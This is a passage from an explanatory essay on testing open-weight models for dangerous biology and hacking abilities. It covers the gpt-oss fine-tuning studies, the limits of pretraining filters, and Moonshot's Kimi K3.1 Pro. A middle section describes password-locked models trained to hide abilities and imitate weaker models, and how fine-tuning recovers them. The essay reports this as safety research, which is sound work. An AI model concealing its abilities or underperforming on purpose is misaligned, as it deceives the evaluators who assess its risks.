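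The comparison with open-weight models supports a different claim, that the release added little to what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so their conclusion about added risk is more cautious. But they warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could together reach a dangerous level.

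### A null result in cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a prepared system to find a hidden string. The model's score on a separate set of professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes a long chain of steps, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints.

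The original gpt-oss never refused in the cybersecurity tests, so refusals can't explain these scores. The model failed largely for reasons unrelated to hacking: it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues conclude that it mostly lacked general skill at long tasks, which further training on hacking challenges did little to improve.

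This inability is real but could be temporary. Better software for tracking the model's progress and dividing up the work might make up for some of these weaknesses without changing the weights. Wallace and colleagues used only simple software for this and list it as a limitation. They estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. That many attempts could be practical for someone searching public code for flaws but risky for someone attacking a live system. An inability argument based on these results would therefore need to be checked again as tools improve, when the weights would already be public.

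### How much the gpt-oss filter contributed

The study gives little support to the idea that gpt-oss was safe because of what OpenAI left out of its pretraining. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. After the same training to stop them from refusing requests, the two models performed about equally well on biology.

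Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering and contrast it with the large effects in *Deep Ignorance*. They suggest that success may depend on how developers implement the filter. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that halving some biology datasets made no visible difference. After halving, a fact that appeared in a hundred documents will still appear in about fifty. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of OpenAI's filter for the most hazardous text, and the two models may have differed in other ways.

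Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker might gain little from further pretraining on biology, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents could improve the model beyond what reinforcement learning achieved. So the study is good evidence about an attacker with computing power and some specialist data, but much weaker evidence about one who has also collected the text that OpenAI removed.

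### Calibrating fine-tuning with hidden abilities

Fine-tuning may fail to reveal an ability because the model lacks it or because the fine-tuning was too weak. Researchers find out how often the fine-tuning is too weak by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether the same fine-tuning brings it back.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations without the password was often enough to fully restore the hidden ability. Fine-tuning on one locked skill could also unlock others, even those with a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked too, when the researchers could grade answers but had no demonstrations.

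Deeb and Roger did a check of this kind using hidden birthdays. Before retraining, the model with the hidden facts would have looked almost the same as one never trained on them, but after retraining their scores differed by more than 50 points.

A null result is stronger evidence the more such checks the method has passed. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers hide an ability in 20 models and fine-tuning reveals it in all of them. The method could still miss 14% of hidden abilities, because a method with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that miss rate, a null result is about seven times as likely if the ability is absent as if it is hidden. Even odds would then become 7:1 in favour of absence, but only if the released model resembles the 20 test models.

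Recovery also depends on how the ability was hidden, so a method that always works on one kind of locked model may fail on another. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built locked models with a method based on circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations. Their hidden abilities were harder to recover than those of ordinary password-locked models. On a programming task, only fine-tuning revealed the hidden ability, while prompting and changing the activations failed.

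Another weakness of reinforcement learning is that it can reward only what the model already does at least occasionally. If a locked model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 10%. Demonstrations avoid this problem because they show the model examples of success.

Wallace and colleagues don't describe testing their methods on a model with a deliberately hidden ability, but some of their results partly make up for this. In biology, the model's score on the threat-creation questions rose from zero, which shows that their training could uncover an ability hidden by refusals. Cybersecurity offered no such check because there were no refusals to remove. However, they also trained the model on successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and this did not help either. Demonstrations worked best on the password-locked models, so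 their failure here makes a hidden hacking ability less likely. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had locked some of gpt-oss's hacking ability behind a password and recovered it with the same demonstrations.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It did not claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro is unable to hack. The aim limits the model's hacking ability only relative to other models, so the permitted level rises as they improve.

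Moonshot found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws grew steadily during its later training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a summary of the announcement, that Moonshot traced this growth to security material in the data for mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

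It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
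| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Few developers publish a comparison with and without a safeguard, and this one shows that the safeguard had at most a modest effect. The version trained without the removal gained 57.2 points over K3, and the removal prevented 9.5 points of that gain, or about a sixth.

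Even that effect may be partly chance. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19), so the test may have contained only 21 tasks, or a small multiple of that. With 21 tasks, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differ by only two tasks. If the versions were equally able and their results independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about a third of the time.

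### What a score of 81% leaves open

Suppose the removal did cause the model to fail two tasks. The model may never have learned a technique those tasks require, or it may know the technique but seldom try it because no reward in training encouraged it to. It would score 81% in either case, but if it already knows the technique, a little practice might restore its score to 90.5%. Otherwise, it would have to learn the technique first.

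The second possibility is a serious one because of how Moonshot built the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started from weights already shaped by K3's pretraining. Removing material from the later stages can't erase what the model learned earlier. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered the data from the start of pretraining.

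Refusal is a less likely explanation for the lower score. In an assessment of K3 published by NIST, the US standards agency, the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. K3.1 Pro also refused nothing in a later British test. If the model is holding back any ability, it is probably failing to use that ability rather than refusing to help.

A fine-tuning test could distinguish between these explanations, but neither Moonshot nor anyone else appears to have published one since the weights came out on November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were released on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so outsiders have been able to run such a test for about a month. However, they don't have the version that scored 90.5%, which would be the best reference model. Moonshot could train a copy of that version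 to hide its ability by failing the same tasks, fine-tune it alongside the released model, and compare how fast they recover. If the released model recovered as quickly as the copy, the removal probably suppressed the skill without preventing the model from acquiring it.

The only outside test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability used the model without fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) that Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, at attacking three simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest one. Faisal (2026) adds in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that the institute ran Kimi as released, through an online interface, and that a successful attack cost about $42.

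This result fits Moonshot's claim about rank, since Mythos 5 was four months old when K3.1 Pro appeared and was not Anthropic's most capable model. It also means that nobody can argue K3.1 Pro is safe because it is unable to carry out attacks of this kind. K3 had averaged 17 of the 32 steps in an earlier simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, so the later training evidently added a lot of hacking ability despite the removal. Nobody had tampered with the model, so the British result is only a lower bound on what a modified version could do.

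### What model cards leave out

Developers usually describe a release in a model card, which explains how they trained and tested the model. Casper and colleagues report that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power the filtering took, which makes filters hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues published both figures for *Deep Ignorance*.

The descriptions of gpt-oss and K3.1 Pro leave out details about training data. Wallace and colleagues name the source of OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss and say roughly how much some biology datasets were cut, but they do not report what share of documents the filter removed. Maier notes that Moonshot's announcement of K3.1 Pro contains no information on training data or computing power.

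The meaning of K3.1 Pro's 81% score depends on the missing figure, the share of security material that the filter caught. If the filter caught nearly all of it, then the model learned to exploit software mostly from ordinary programming, and a better filter would not have helped much. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, because offensive hacking overlaps heavily with useful skills such as defending software. If the filter missed half the material, the score would be little evidence of what thorough filtering could achieve.
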